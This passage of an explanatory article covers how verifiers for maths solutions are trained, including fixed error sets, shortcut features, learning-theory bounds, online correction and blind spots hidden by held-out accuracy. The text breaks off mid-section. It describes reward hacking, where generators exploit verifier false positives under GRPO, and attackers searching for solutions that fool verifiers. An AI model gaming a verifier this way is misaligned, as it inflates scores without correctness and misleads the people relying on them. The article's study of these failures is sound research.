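# Why verifiers trained on a fixed set of incorrect solutions miss new kinds of error, and how training against an attacker changes this

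## What a verifier is and how it learns from labelled solutions

A verifier is a model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a score for how likely the solution is to be correct. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers from a language model and to train language models to write better ones. Researchers have tested verifiers mainly on mathematics, because people can usually agree on whether a mathematical solution is right.

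Developers train most verifiers by collecting solutions, labelling each one correct or incorrect, and teaching the verifier to reproduce the labels. In static training they do this once, on a fixed set. The verifier then tends to reject errors that were in the set, but it may accept kinds of error that were not. One remedy is to have an attacker, which can be a person, a search procedure or another model, look for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The developers then retrain the verifier on any it finds.

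### A problem with two solutions

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from school mathematics. Tim replaces a $60-a-month cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 a month each, but Tim gets 20% off for taking them together. How much does Tim save?

In the correct solution, Hulu and Disney Plus cost 20 dollars together, or 16 after the discount. Netflix brings the total to 26 dollars, so Tim saves 34.

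In one incorrect solution, the bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus costs 10 dollars, or 8 after the discount. Adding Netflix brings the total to 18 dollars, so Tim saves 42.

The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, but the solution is wrong because it ignores the word "each". Ignoring a condition is one failure mode, or kind of error. A verifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained on school problems gave this solution a score of 0.999, where 1 means certainly correct. Another verifier from the same study, which writes out a check of each step before giving a verdict, gave it 0.0015, so a model could detect the error even though the first verifier had not learned to.

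### The recipe of 2021

The usual way to train a verifier comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The OpenAI team worked with GPT-3, a language model that often made a mistake partway through a calculation and could not recover from it. They had the model attempt each problem many times and used a second model to choose among the attempts. For this they collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems with written solutions of two to eight steps. They kept about 7,500 problems for training and proceeded as follows.

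1. They trained a GPT-3 model on the problems and their written solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data. This model was the generator.
2. They sampled 100 solutions from the generator for each training problem. A solution counted as correct if it reached the known final answer, and as incorrect if it did not.
3. They trained a separate model, the verifier, for one epoch on the resulting collection of roughly 750,000 labelled solutions.

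The generator's training stopped after two epochs because its solutions became less varied after that, and the verifier needed variety to learn from. Labelling the solutions by their final answers took almost no effort, but some labels were wrong because flawed reasoning can still produce the right number.

A 6-billion-parameter model that used a verifier of the same size to choose among its own attempts did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. The verifier did not help when the training set was very small. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was because it memorised the correct answers before it could learn what correct reasoning has in common.

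Training needs a number that measures how badly the verifier is doing, called the loss. The common choice is binary cross-entropy, which Zhang and colleagues write as:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+)\sim D_{\text{correct}}}\big[\log r_\theta(x, y^+)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^-)\sim D_{\text{incorrect}}}\big[\log\big(1 - r_\theta(x, y^-)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y^+$ a correct solution to it and $y^-$ an incorrect one. $D_{\text{correct}}$ and $D_{\text{incorrect}}$ are the correct and incorrect parts of the labelled collection, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the part named beneath it. The verifier's parameters, which training adjusts, are written $\theta$. The verifier computes the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ by passing a raw output $z$ through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural.

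The first term is small when correct solutions score near 1, and the second is small when incorrect solutions score near 0. An incorrect solution adds a penalty of about 0.01 if it scores 0.01, 0.69 if it scores 0.5, and 6.9 if it scores 0.999. If the streaming mistake had been in the training set, its penalty would have been about ten times the penalty for a score of 0.5, and training would have lowered its score sharply. Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between score and label as their loss, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

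The source of $D_{\text{incorrect}}$ matters more. The set contains the mistakes one generator made on the training problems, not examples chosen to cover every possible error. It may therefore include thousands of examples of a mistake the generator makes often and none of one it makes rarely. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers much smaller than the generator still worked remarkably well, which suggested to them that a verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to distinguish between a given generator's solutions, rather than checking them thoroughly.

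The training method has changed little since. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) sampled 16 responses to each training question from MATH, a set of competition problems, labelled them against the known answers and trained its verifier with binary cross-entropy. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) collected one response from each of ten language models to each of 32,000 problems, then discarded the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong. Its loss compares solutions in pairs and is small when each correct solution outscores each incorrect one. Ten models make more varied mistakes than one, but the set is still fixed and contains only mistakes that models made while answering normally.

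### Whole solutions, single steps and other checkers

The verifiers described so far, called outcome reward models, learn from one label per solution. A process reward model scores each step instead. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier of this kind, which answers yes if the latest step is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, and no otherwise. It accepts a solution only if the answer is yes at every step. Otherwise, it reports the first step that failed, which in Tim's case is the line that gives the bundle's price as 8 dollars.

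Step labels are harder to get than outcome labels. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), human annotation gives good labels but costs a lot, so many developers either infer whether a step was right from the outcomes of solutions or ask a language model to judge it. In the experiments of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a verifier trained on step labels was better at choosing among 500 solutions than verifiers trained on outcome labels, regardless of the amount of training data. Step labels show where each error is, but they still cover only errors that some generator made.

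Many systems use a rule-based checker instead of a learned verifier. The checker is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers, because hand-written rules don't cover some equivalent forms, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A rule-based checker also needs the correct answer in advance and does not check the reasoning.

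Formal proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every inference of a proof. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project in which one language model wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose and another turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. The kernel then guaranteed that the proof was correct, which neither model could do. However, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement captures the problem somebody meant to solve.

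A learned verifier can score an ordinary written argument about an open question, because it needs neither a known answer nor a translation into Lean. For much of what language models write, it is the only automatic check available. But its scores are not guaranteed to be correct, so its errors need careful description.

### False positives and false negatives

Developers turn a score into a verdict by setting a threshold, such as 0.5, and accepting any solution that scores above it. This gives four possible outcomes, because the verifier can accept or reject a correct solution and accept or reject an incorrect one.

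| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is correct** | True positive | False negative |
| **Solution is incorrect** | False positive | True negative |

The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually raises the false-negative rate.

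An ideal verifier is sound, meaning it never accepts an incorrect solution, and complete, meaning it accepts every correct one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Soundness covers every incorrect solution that anyone could write, whereas a measured false-positive rate covers only the incorrect solutions in a sample.

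For this reason, a false-positive rate means little unless we know which solutions it was measured on. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. The researchers deliberately kept plausible proofs on which a verifier had wavered. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to act as a verifier, accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones. Both false-positive rates would probably have been lower on a sample with cruder mistakes.

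### Choosing the best of *n* solutions

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-*n* selection. The generator writes $n$ solutions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a problem $x$, the verifier gives each one a score $r_\theta(x, y_i)$, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues mostly used $n = 100$.

When a verifier is used for selection, false positives do more harm than their frequency on a test set implies, because a test set counts each wrong solution only once. Suppose that one sample in a hundred is a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. The system returns the highest-scoring of its $n$ samples, so a single such solution makes the result wrong. If the samples are independent, the chance of drawing at least one is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% for 100 samples and 98% for 400. A false negative does much less harm, because another correct solution can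 take the rejected one's place.

Real problems differ in how often solutions that fool the verifier turn up, but the effect is visible in experiments. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding such solutions. Montgomery and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, a hard school competition. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, while ignoring the verifier and choosing the most common answer gave 66.6%. The verifier's scores were still useful, since adding them up for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the largest total gave 68.8%.

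### Supplying the reward

The other main use is in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. A verifier can supply the reward. In a common method called GRPO, the generator writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same problem, and solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, often 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The method then compares each solution with its group:

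$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If the verifier accepts one solution in a group of four wrong ones, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each. Training then steers the generator towards that mistake, and the next batch is likely to contain more of it. On a test set, the same false positive would change only one result. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. When a generator raises its score this way without becoming more correct, researchers call it reward hacking.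 False negatives also distort training, but the generator can still learn from correct solutions as long as the verifier accepts some of them.

DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath-V2 system uses a learned verifier in this role. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to write an analysis of a proof and predict its score. They used the predicted score as the reward for a proof generator. Many of the problems ask for a proof and have no final answer, so comparing final answers would not have worked. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

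NVIDIA's Nemotron system largely followed this reward design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system officially entered the 2026 Olympiad and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The system also uses its verifiers to decide when to stop searching for a proof. A false positive ends the search on an invalid proof, while a false negative only causes delay, because the rejected proof stays in the pool. The developers therefore collected 16 judgments of each proof and accepted it only if all 16 gave full marks. On 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of those that a jury of three other language models judged incorrect and rejected 81.3% of those the jury judged correct. Requiring full marks from only 14 of the 16 judgments would have cut the false-negative rate to 59.4% but raised the false-positive rate to 17.0%.

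Even with this caution, the system's own verifiers overestimated its score, putting the total at about 32 points at the end of the contest. The separate jury reached about the same total when it graded the proofs afterwards. The official score was two points lower, with the whole difference coming from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues concluded that the models probably shared a blind spot, a kind of incorrect solution that a verifier accepts most of the time.

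## What a fixed set of incorrect solutions leaves the verifier free to get wrong

Many verifiers can give the right verdict on every solution in a labelled set but different verdicts on solutions outside it. Their training loss can be identical, so which one a developer gets may depend on arbitrary details such as the random numbers that initialise the network.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Underspecification is a problem when the models behave differently on other data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that such differences must be possible, because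 the training objective measures errors only on data like the training set.

### Layout or validity

Suppose a verifier can see only two features of a solution. The feature $v$ is +1 if every step is valid and −1 if not. The feature $l$ is +1 if the solution is neatly laid out and −1 if it is messy. The verifier gives each feature a weight and passes the total through the sigmoid function:

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_v v + w_l l)}}$$

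Half of the training solutions are correct. In this set, every valid solution is neat and every invalid one is messy, perhaps because the generator's formatting tends to get worse when its reasoning goes wrong. So $v$ and $l$ are equal for every training solution, and the score on these solutions depends only on the sum $w_v + w_l$. Any two verifiers with the same sum therefore have the same training loss.

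| $w_v$ | $w_l$ | Average training loss | Score of a neat but invalid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

The verifier in the top row checks the reasoning and the one in the bottom row checks only the layout, but both have the same loss.

Training does end at one of these pairs of weights, but for reasons unrelated to correctness. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero and the features are the same size, the weights stay equal and training ends in the middle row. If layout instead has values of +3 and −3, its weight grows three times as fast as the other, and a neat but invalid solution scores 0.96 when the training loss reaches 0.018. In a real network, layout is probably easier to learn than validity, because it is visible on the surface and validity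 has to be calculated.

Researchers call a feature like layout a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes a solution correct. A single neat but invalid training example would expose this shortcut, because the layout-only verifier would have a loss of 4.0 on it. But if only one training solution in a thousand were like this, the average loss would rise by just 0.004, so training would only weakly push the verifier to stop relying on layout.

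Sometimes training even favours the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, possibly using information that was not in the photograph, so the most accurate model on that data had to use the ink. Labels based on final answers can have a similar effect, because training would penalise a verifier that checked the reasoning perfectly whenever it rejected a flawed solution with the right final answer.

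### Equally accurate models that disagree

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much equally accurate reward models can differ. The models they studied score responses mostly by how much people would like them, rather than by whether they are correct. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same task data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On a summarisation task, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

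When two of these models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between outputs of similar quality, but models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen output a much lower reward than the model that chose it did. The models differed only in their random seeds, so the training data cannot have determined which output each model would prefer.

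Verifiers for mathematics show a similar pattern. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, altered solutions in controlled ways and recorded how the scores of two public process reward models changed. Rewording a solution or changing its length moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, for both models. The results for real errors were less consistent:

- When the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated problem, the score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B typically fell by about 0.8, while the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B hardly moved.
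- When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, the Qwen model's score dropped by a full point for some solutions and barely changed for many others. The Skywork model penalised these solutions less overall.

Tiwari and colleagues infer that the two models rely on different heuristics. This comparison is less controlled than the one with T5, because the models also had different training objectives. But it shows that a verifier can correctly ignore style and still miss a class of errors that another verifier catches.

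The unrelated-problem test also fits an earlier result. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that deleting the problem statement had little effect on leading reward models' scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning had a large effect. A verifier that works this way would probably miss the mistake about Tim's streaming services, because the wrong solution is internally consistent and only the word "each" in the problem contradicts it.

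### What a guarantee of 1% error allows

More examples rule out more verifiers, and we can use learning theory to calculate how many are enough. The relevant theory comes from *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by most of the team behind *Verify to Amplify*.

Let $H$ be the set of verifiers the learner can choose from and $|H|$ their number. One of them is assumed to be perfect. Training examples come independently from a fixed distribution $D$ of problems and solutions, and each label gives the first faulty step, if there is one. The learner picks any verifier in $H$ that makes no mistake on the examples. Balcan and colleagues call the result a simple verifier. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new solutions from $D$ is at most $\epsilon$, provided the number of examples is at least:

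$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

To prove the formula, call a verifier bad if its error on $D$ is at least $\epsilon$. A bad verifier judges one random example correctly with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad verifiers, so the probability that any of them judges all $m$ examples correctly is at most $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

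For a million verifiers, an error of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives $100 \times (13.8 + 3.0)$, or about 1,700 examples. Doubling the number of verifiers adds only 69 more.

But the 1% is an average over $D$, so the errors can all be of one kind. Suppose that solutions which ignore a condition make up 0.5% of $D$. A verifier that accepts all of them and judges everything else correctly has an error of 0.5%, which is within the guarantee. A sample of 1,700 would contain eight or nine such solutions on average. The learner's verifier must reject those, but it could accept every other solution that ignores a condition and still meet the guarantee. A failure mode that occurs once in 10,000 solutions has about an 84% chance of not appearing in the sample.

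For an infinite set of verifiers, the theory replaces $\ln|H|$ with a quantity based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension of $H$ is the largest number of inputs on which the verifiers in $H$ can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, $H$ might contain all verifiers that compute the same number from a solution and accept the solution if that number lies between two limits, which differ from verifier to verifier. These verifiers can produce all four patterns on two different numbers, but on three, none can accept the smallest and largest while rejecting the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, even though $H$ is infinite. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and only with the logarithm of the longest solution's length.

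The guarantee also covers only solutions drawn from $D$, and revising a solution in response to the verifier takes it outside $D$. If a verifier reports that step 4 is wrong, the natural response is to rewrite step 4 and resubmit the solution, repeating this until the verifier accepts. By then, the generator has had many attempts at getting past the verifier. Balcan and colleagues write that the feedback "may be the very reason why there is a distribution shift." This happens even without an attacker, when the generator is only trying to fix its mistakes.

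### Negatives from every wrong turn

The 2025 paper therefore sets a stricter goal. A "trustable" verifier must reject every wrong solution, wherever it came from, for all but a share $\epsilon$ of problems. The problems still come from a fixed distribution.

Balcan and colleagues reach this goal by constructing the incorrect solutions instead of waiting for a generator to make them. For each training problem:

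1. They take all the correct solutions and arrange them as a tree. The problem is the root, and each branch is a correct way to continue.
2. At every point in the tree, they list every possible next step that does not continue one of the correct solutions.
3. They append each of these steps to the steps before it and label the result incorrect.

In Tim's problem, a correct solution might begin with the statement that Hulu and Disney Plus together cost 20 dollars. The constructed negatives would include the same sentence with 10 dollars, 11 dollars and every other wrong price. The training set would then contain the mistake that Zhang and colleagues' verifier missed, even if no generator had made it.

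One wrong step per example is enough, because every wrong solution must leave the tree at some step. A verifier that accepts the whole solution must accept that step, which is in the training set for that problem. So a verifier that would accept even one wrong solution to a training problem makes at least one mistake in training. The earlier proof then applies with problems in place of solutions. For the same values of $|H|$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, about 1,700 problems are enough.

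The method works only if the developers have every correct solution to each training problem, because it treats any solution missing from the tree as wrong. If none of the known solutions to Tim's problem started with the price of Netflix, the verifier would learn to reject a solution that did, even a correct one. The possible steps must also be few enough to list. This is realistic for a sliding-tile puzzle, where each position allows only a few moves, but not for prose. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different steps of 20 tokens.

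### Learning soundness from correct solutions alone

Most problems have too many correct solutions to collect. Balcan and colleagues therefore also consider a learner that sees one random correct solution for each training problem and no incorrect ones. This learner can still be perfectly sound. It keeps every verifier in $H$ that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new solution only if all of those verifiers do. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the learner never accepts a wrong solution.

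The price is that this cautious verifier also rejects correct solutions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of correct solutions it rejects is at most:

$$\frac{|H|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Here $|H|$ appears without a logarithm. For a million verifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing the share to 1% takes about 69 million examples, compared with 1,700 for the simple verifier.

To show that the dependence on $|H|$ is unavoidable in general, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible solutions to one problem into $|H|$ groups, one of which is wrong. Each verifier rejects exactly one group and accepts the rest. A correct solution from group 7 shows only that group 7 is correct, so each example rules out at most one verifier. If there are a million groups and the learner has seen 250,000 examples, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions must also accept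 many groups the learner has seen no examples from. The wrong group is among them with probability at least one third.

The figure of 69 million is an upper bound that covers every possible $H$, and some sets need far fewer examples. In the case with a million groups, about 4.6 million random examples would leave only 1% of the groups unseen. Structure can reduce the number much further. For example, suppose there are 20 axioms, some of them valid, and the set has one verifier for each subset of them, which accepts a proof only if all its steps are in that subset. This set also has about a million verifiers, but the learner only has to list the axioms it has seen in correct proofs, so the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of verifiers. The difference is that any two of these verifiers can be combined into another verifier in the set, which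 accepts only what both accept. Nobody knows whether checking ordinary mathematical prose has such a convenient structure.

### A budget for soundness mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Balcan and colleagues treat verification as online learning, so the verifier keeps learning while it is in use. In each round it receives a problem and a solution and names the first faulty step, or says there is none. An expert then reveals the correct verdict, and the verifier updates. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it names a step too late or misses the fault, and a completeness mistake if it names a step too early. The solutions can arrive in any order and from any source, so the results also cover an attacker who chooses each one to cause a mistake.

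If both kinds of mistake count equally, a majority vote works well. The learner keeps every verifier in $H$ that has been right so far and follows the majority at each step. When the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of the remaining verifiers. A million verifiers can be halved only 19 times before one is left, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, whatever the attacker does.

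Perfect soundness can require many more mistakes. A learner that may never accept a wrong step has to reject whenever any remaining verifier rejects. Suppose each of the million verifiers rejects exactly one solution, and each rejects a different one. The learner can then wrongly reject 999,999 correct solutions before it knows which one is bad. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the bad solution turns up, learn from the correction, and make no further mistakes.

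Balcan and colleagues prove a bound that covers every set $H$ of a given size. For a million verifiers, it works out as follows.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds in total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

These figures depend on the expert correcting the verifier each time. A verifier trained on a fixed set of solutions gets no such corrections, so it can repeat the same soundness mistake indefinitely.

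### Why recordings are not enough

Training the verifier on recordings of a generator working while an expert checks it does not give the same benefit. Researchers in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions, ran into this problem much earlier.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a model to steer in a racing game, among other tasks. A model trained only on an expert's driving has examples from only the parts of the road where the expert drove. One mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it is likely to make more. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step on the expert's path, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps of its own driving. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with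 an average of 0.1 if mistakes did not lead to others.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive:

1. The developers train a model on the expert's drives.
2. The model drives, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action.
3. The developers add these labels to the existing data and train a new model on everything.
4. They repeat the second and third steps.

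After enough rounds, at least one of the models makes a number of mistakes that grows with $T$ rather than $T^2$, provided that some model can fit all the collected data well and the expert could recover quickly from a single error.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues prove a related result for verifiers. They construct a case with two pools of possible steps. The small pool has $n$ steps, of which a fixed share, say a third, are wrong. The large pool has at least $8m$ steps, where $m$ is the number of recorded steps, and only one of them is wrong. If a third of the small pool is wrong, the set of possible verifiers has VC dimension $n/3 + 1$.

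The generator usually takes its next step from the large pool and occasionally from the small one. But if the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the generator proposes the hidden wrong step half the time from then on. The recordings come from runs with a perfect verifier, which never rejects a correct step, so they don't include this behaviour.

Suppose the small pool has 900 steps and there are 90,000 recorded steps. The generator draws from the small pool so rarely that only about 112 of the recordings come from it, and nearly 800 of its steps never appear. The hidden wrong step is probably missing as well. A verifier trained on these recordings has to treat the unseen steps somehow, and each option has a cost:

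- If it rejects most unseen steps in the large pool, it rejects correct steps constantly, because all but one of them are correct.
- If it accepts most unseen steps in both pools, it accepts many of the wrong ones in the small pool.
- If it accepts most unseen steps in the large pool but rejects most of those in the small pool, it sometimes rejects a correct step. The generator then starts proposing the hidden wrong step, which the verifier is likely to accept.

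A verifier trained on a fixed set of incorrect solutions has a soundness error at least proportional to $n/m$, unless it rejects correct steps at a constant rate. When a verifier is trained on its own interactions with the generator, the expert corrects it the first time it accepts the hidden wrong step, and it does not make that mistake again. Its soundness error is about $1/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is smaller by a factor of $n$, which is proportional to the VC dimension.

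The interactive verifier still wrongly rejects correct steps at a rate of about $n/m$, so interaction changes the kind of error more than the total. Balcan and colleagues note that later work in imitation learning had found conditions under which recordings do as well as interaction on total error. The proof is also limited, because with a third of the small pool wrong, its lower bound on soundness error is only about $0.001 \times n/m$. The theorem therefore does not establish any gap until $n$ is well above a thousand.

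### Where neural verifiers depart from the theory

Underspecification is a problem regardless of these theorems, but their numbers depend on assumptions that neural verifiers do not meet.

The main results assume that $H$ contains a perfect verifier, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network judging free-form mathematics. The 2025 paper also has a version without this assumption, in which the learner only has to come within $\epsilon$ of the best verifier in $H$. For a million verifiers and the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, its proof requires about 350,000 examples instead of 1,700. Even the best verifier in $H$ may miss some kinds of error.

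A million is also far too small a number. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier with 6 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it has $2^{96\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and under the formula for simple verifiers it would need more than six trillion labelled solutions. Cobbe and colleagues had about 750,000, and their verifier was still useful. Pretraining and gradient descent evidently favour verifiers that generalise reasonably well. But the theorems do not describe this bias, which also determines how the verifier treats unfamiliar errors.

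The learning algorithms are idealised too. No one can run every neural network that fits a training set and accept only what all of them accept. Balcan and colleagues say that their online algorithms may not be computationally efficient. Those algorithms permanently discard every verifier that has made a mistake, whereas a network that trains on a correction may improve on little besides that example, or get worse on others. The theorems also assume that the expert's labels are always right, but final-answer labels and human graders are sometimes wrong.

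The lower bounds have a different limitation. They describe worst cases, so they show that some sets of verifiers and some generators cause these problems, but not that the ones in use do. Balcan and colleagues designed their generator to propose its one hidden error after a wrongful rejection, but a language model that revises its work in response to feedback need not behave that way.

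## Why high held-out accuracy can hide a blind spot

Before training a verifier, developers usually set aside some of the labelled solutions, then later measure the fraction of these that the verifier judges correctly, called its held-out accuracy. This is a good test of whether the verifier has just memorised its training examples. But the held-out solutions come from the same source as the training set, so an error that is rare in one is usually rare in the other. Held-out accuracy is also an average, like the 1% error guarantee, so it can be excellent even if the verifier accepts a rare error nearly every time.

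### The false-positive rate as a weighted average

Suppose we sort the incorrect solutions from some source by the kind of error they contain, counting each solution once. The false-positive rate is then:

$$\text{FPR} = \sum_k p_k\, a_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of incorrect solutions that contain error kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the share of those solutions that the verifier accepts. $p_k$ depends on the source of the solutions, while $a_k$ depends mainly on the verifier. The following figures are invented.

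| Kind of error | Share of incorrect solutions | Acceptance rate | Contribution to false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 60% | 2% | 1.2 points |
| Wrong formula | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
| Invented step | 9.9% | 10% | 1.0 points |
| Ignored condition | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1 points |

The verifier misses almost every ignored condition, but its overall false-positive rate is only 3.8%. If half of the held-out solutions are correct and the verifier rejects 4% of those, its held-out accuracy is 96.1%. Removing the blind spot would raise its accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points.

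A different generator might ignore conditions much more often, so that this error makes up half of its incorrect solutions. If the other kinds of error kept their relative proportions, the same verifier's false-positive rate would rise to about 49%. Even if ignored conditions made up only a tenth of the errors, the rate would be 12.8%, more than three times the measured rate.

The original test set may not contain the error. With 1,000 incorrect solutions, the chance that none ignores a condition is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. If one does, it typically raises the number of false positives from about 37 to 38, but chance alone moves that number by about six in either direction. Developers would need about 3,000 incorrect solutions for a 95% chance of including at least one that ignores a condition.

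In best-of-*n* selection, a single solution that ignores a condition spoils the result if it gets the highest score. If one in 1,000 incorrect solutions has this error, a generator that writes 1,000 incorrect solutions has a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### Stronger generators make less obvious errors

The mix of errors varies from one generator to another. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models write solutions and judge one another's. The judges had no reference answers and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The mathematics part used 2,347 problems from eight test sets.

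The researchers measured the true-negative rate, which is the share of incorrect solutions that a verifier rejects. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions from the weaker generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other verifiers also did worse on stronger generators' mistakes.

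To find out why, Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors in the solutions, such as self-contradictions. These became rarer as the generators got stronger. In the cases they examined, strong generators tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. This matches the change in proportions in the invented example, although the verifier may also accept a given kind of error more often if a stronger generator makes it less visible.

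The effect also changes how much a verifier helps. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes.

Wrong reference answers might explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%. A strong generator makes fewer real mistakes, so correct solutions mislabeled as wrong would make up a larger share of its supposed errors. The study also compares different generators rather than one generator at different stages of training, and its verifiers were prompted general-purpose models.

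Gupta and Joshi cite the result in their survey and note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that such tests understate how often a generator in training finds false positives it can exploit, but say that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. They also report that a process reward model trained in advance loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, which is some evidence that verifiers get worse in that setting.

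### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in training

If held-out accuracy measured everything that matters, a much more accurate verifier should also be a much better source of reward. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this. Its verifiers have an easier task than most discussed so far, because they receive the correct answer and only have to decide whether a response's final answer matches it. The researchers trained 14 of them on 43,204 labelled examples built from the responses of 15 language models.

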